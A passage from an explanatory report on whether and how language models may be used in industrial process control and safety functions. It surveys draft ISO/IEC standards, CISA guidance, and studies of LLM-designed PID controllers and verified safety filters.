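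TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, was still a draft in mid-2026. It will set requirements, whereas TR 5469 only provides information. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists three subjects for Part 1: AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a tool to design and verify safety functions. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance from a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts. Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In a notice for a webinar on 30 June, the consultancy Reynolds & Moore warned that the content could still change.

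*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) contains the most direct official statement on language models. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it with Australia's cyber agency and seven other partners to cover the computers that run physical equipment. It states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The guidance is voluntary and leaves room for some uses of language models in a plant, mainly in business systems, where they might work on data exported from the control network.

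For other uses, CISA and its partners recommend having a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and thresholds for when to do so. They also advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. A person could check the output of a supervisor that sets a target every two hours, but nobody could carefully check the 1,440 labels a day that the reactor needs. The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment by hand. If the fallback is a person, the premise that it is always available could therefore be false.

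Human oversight can add risk. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not notice black ice, does not understand why an autonomous car is going so slowly, and takes over.

### Where to allow a language model

The strictest common position is to keep language models out of safety functions. The agencies' statement and the testing arithmetic both support it. Following it in the reactor would sacrifice almost nothing, because a few lines of ordinary code can do the filter's job. The argument is weaker where no conventional device can detect the danger. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the automation company Pepperl+Fuchs, says in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025) that anyone who used AI in a safety system today would have to justify that risk after an accident. But he adds that engineers may one day have to justify not using AI that would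 have prevented an accident. This second point is plausible for recognising people near a machine, but less plausible for measuring temperature.

A second position allows the model to supervise a verified controller. The model then has time to read logs and notes, and the plant can run without it for hours. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (Shou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a water tank in which a language model failed to regulate the process directly. When the model adjusted a PID controller's gains instead, the response improved under normal conditions, but the adjustments became irregular when the sensor drifted. Supervision therefore still needs limits that the model cannot change, such as a clamp on targets or a list of tested gains with a minimum time between switches.

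Others would let the model act directly behind a filter, as in the reactor argument. The safety case can be just as strong, since the filter's guarantee covers malicious labels as well as mistaken ones, but the performance case still depends on error rates that may change suddenly. Direct action also makes it harder to isolate the model from the control network. CISA and its partners prefer to send data out of that network without giving AI systems lasting access to it, but a model that issues a label every minute needs that access.

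Using a language model also needs to be justified. The threshold rule already keeps the reactor within about 0.7 degrees, so a model that sees only the temperature adds complexity for little gain. Letting the model act directly makes more sense if it can use information that the rule cannot, but even then it might be possible to pass that information to a conventional controller as a change of target.

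These three positions are compatible as long as the filter and the fallback contain no language model. Their supporters differ mainly on whether the benefits justify the extra work and the loss of separation.

### Using the model only at design time

The last option is to take the language model out of the running loop. The model writes the controller, engineers check it, and only the checked code runs the plant. The model's random outputs, delays and updates then no longer affect the plant during operation, and ordinary control theory applies because equations describe every part of the loop.

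Shou and colleagues had language models propose the three gains of a PID controller for simulated chemical processes. The software accepted a proposal only if the simulated output settled, overshot the target by less than 15% and ended within 1% of it. Otherwise it sent the model a description of the problem and prompted it to try again. On 200 test processes, two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, ended with acceptable gains in 75% to 89% of cases. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, proposed acceptable gains on its first try in 86.5% of cases after training on 40,000 examples, and in 94% after further training that rewarded stability and good performance.

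The 6% failure rate here only wastes some computing time, because the failed gains never reach the plant. The same rate would be alarming for a controller that acts every minute. The benefit is less clear, because the training examples came from a standard tuning formula, and an engineer who already has a good model of the process could use that formula directly.

*An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (Luna Rueda, Hellgardt and colleagues, 2026) automated more of the work. The workflow gave GPT-5.4 the equations of a gas preheater, a tank whose pressure and temperature affect each other. The model decided which input should control which output, then wrote the controller, the simulation and the tuning program. After each step, the software checked that the new file had valid syntax, loaded correctly and provided the expected functions. It sent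 failed files back to the model with the error message.

Tuning cut the error score by about 26.5% from that of the workflow's own first controller, which doesn't show how the result compares with an engineer's design. The score multiplies the average error by the largest one, so if both fell by the same proportion, each fell by about 14%. Luna Rueda and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not guarantee that the code does what it should. GPT-5.4 also wrote the code that converts the units and scores the controller, so a mistake there could distort the test as well as the design.

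A machine-checked proof is stronger evidence than a simulation because it covers every case the theorem describes. A small, trusted program checks each step, so the proof is equally reliable whether a person or a language model wrote it. The main obstacle has been the effort needed to write such proofs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

The reactor's filter is much smaller than seL4. Engineers could ask a language model to write both the filter and a proof that the filter keeps the modelled temperature within 8 degrees for every permitted disturbance. The proof would catch mistakes that tests can easily miss. For example, if the code rounded the exact limit for HOLD, 7.0909… degrees, up to 7.1, the temperature could reach 8.01 and the proof would fail.

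People still have to check that the theorem expresses the property they want. A proof that the program never crashes would not show that it chooses COOL at the right temperature, and a proof about temperature would not cover pressure. The theorem also assumes that the plant equation is correct. If the cooling valve sticks half open, COOL lowers the temperature by only half a degree, and recovery is guaranteed only when the reactor is within 3 degrees above its target. The verified filter would still allow HEAT at 6 degrees, because its proof assumes full cooling.
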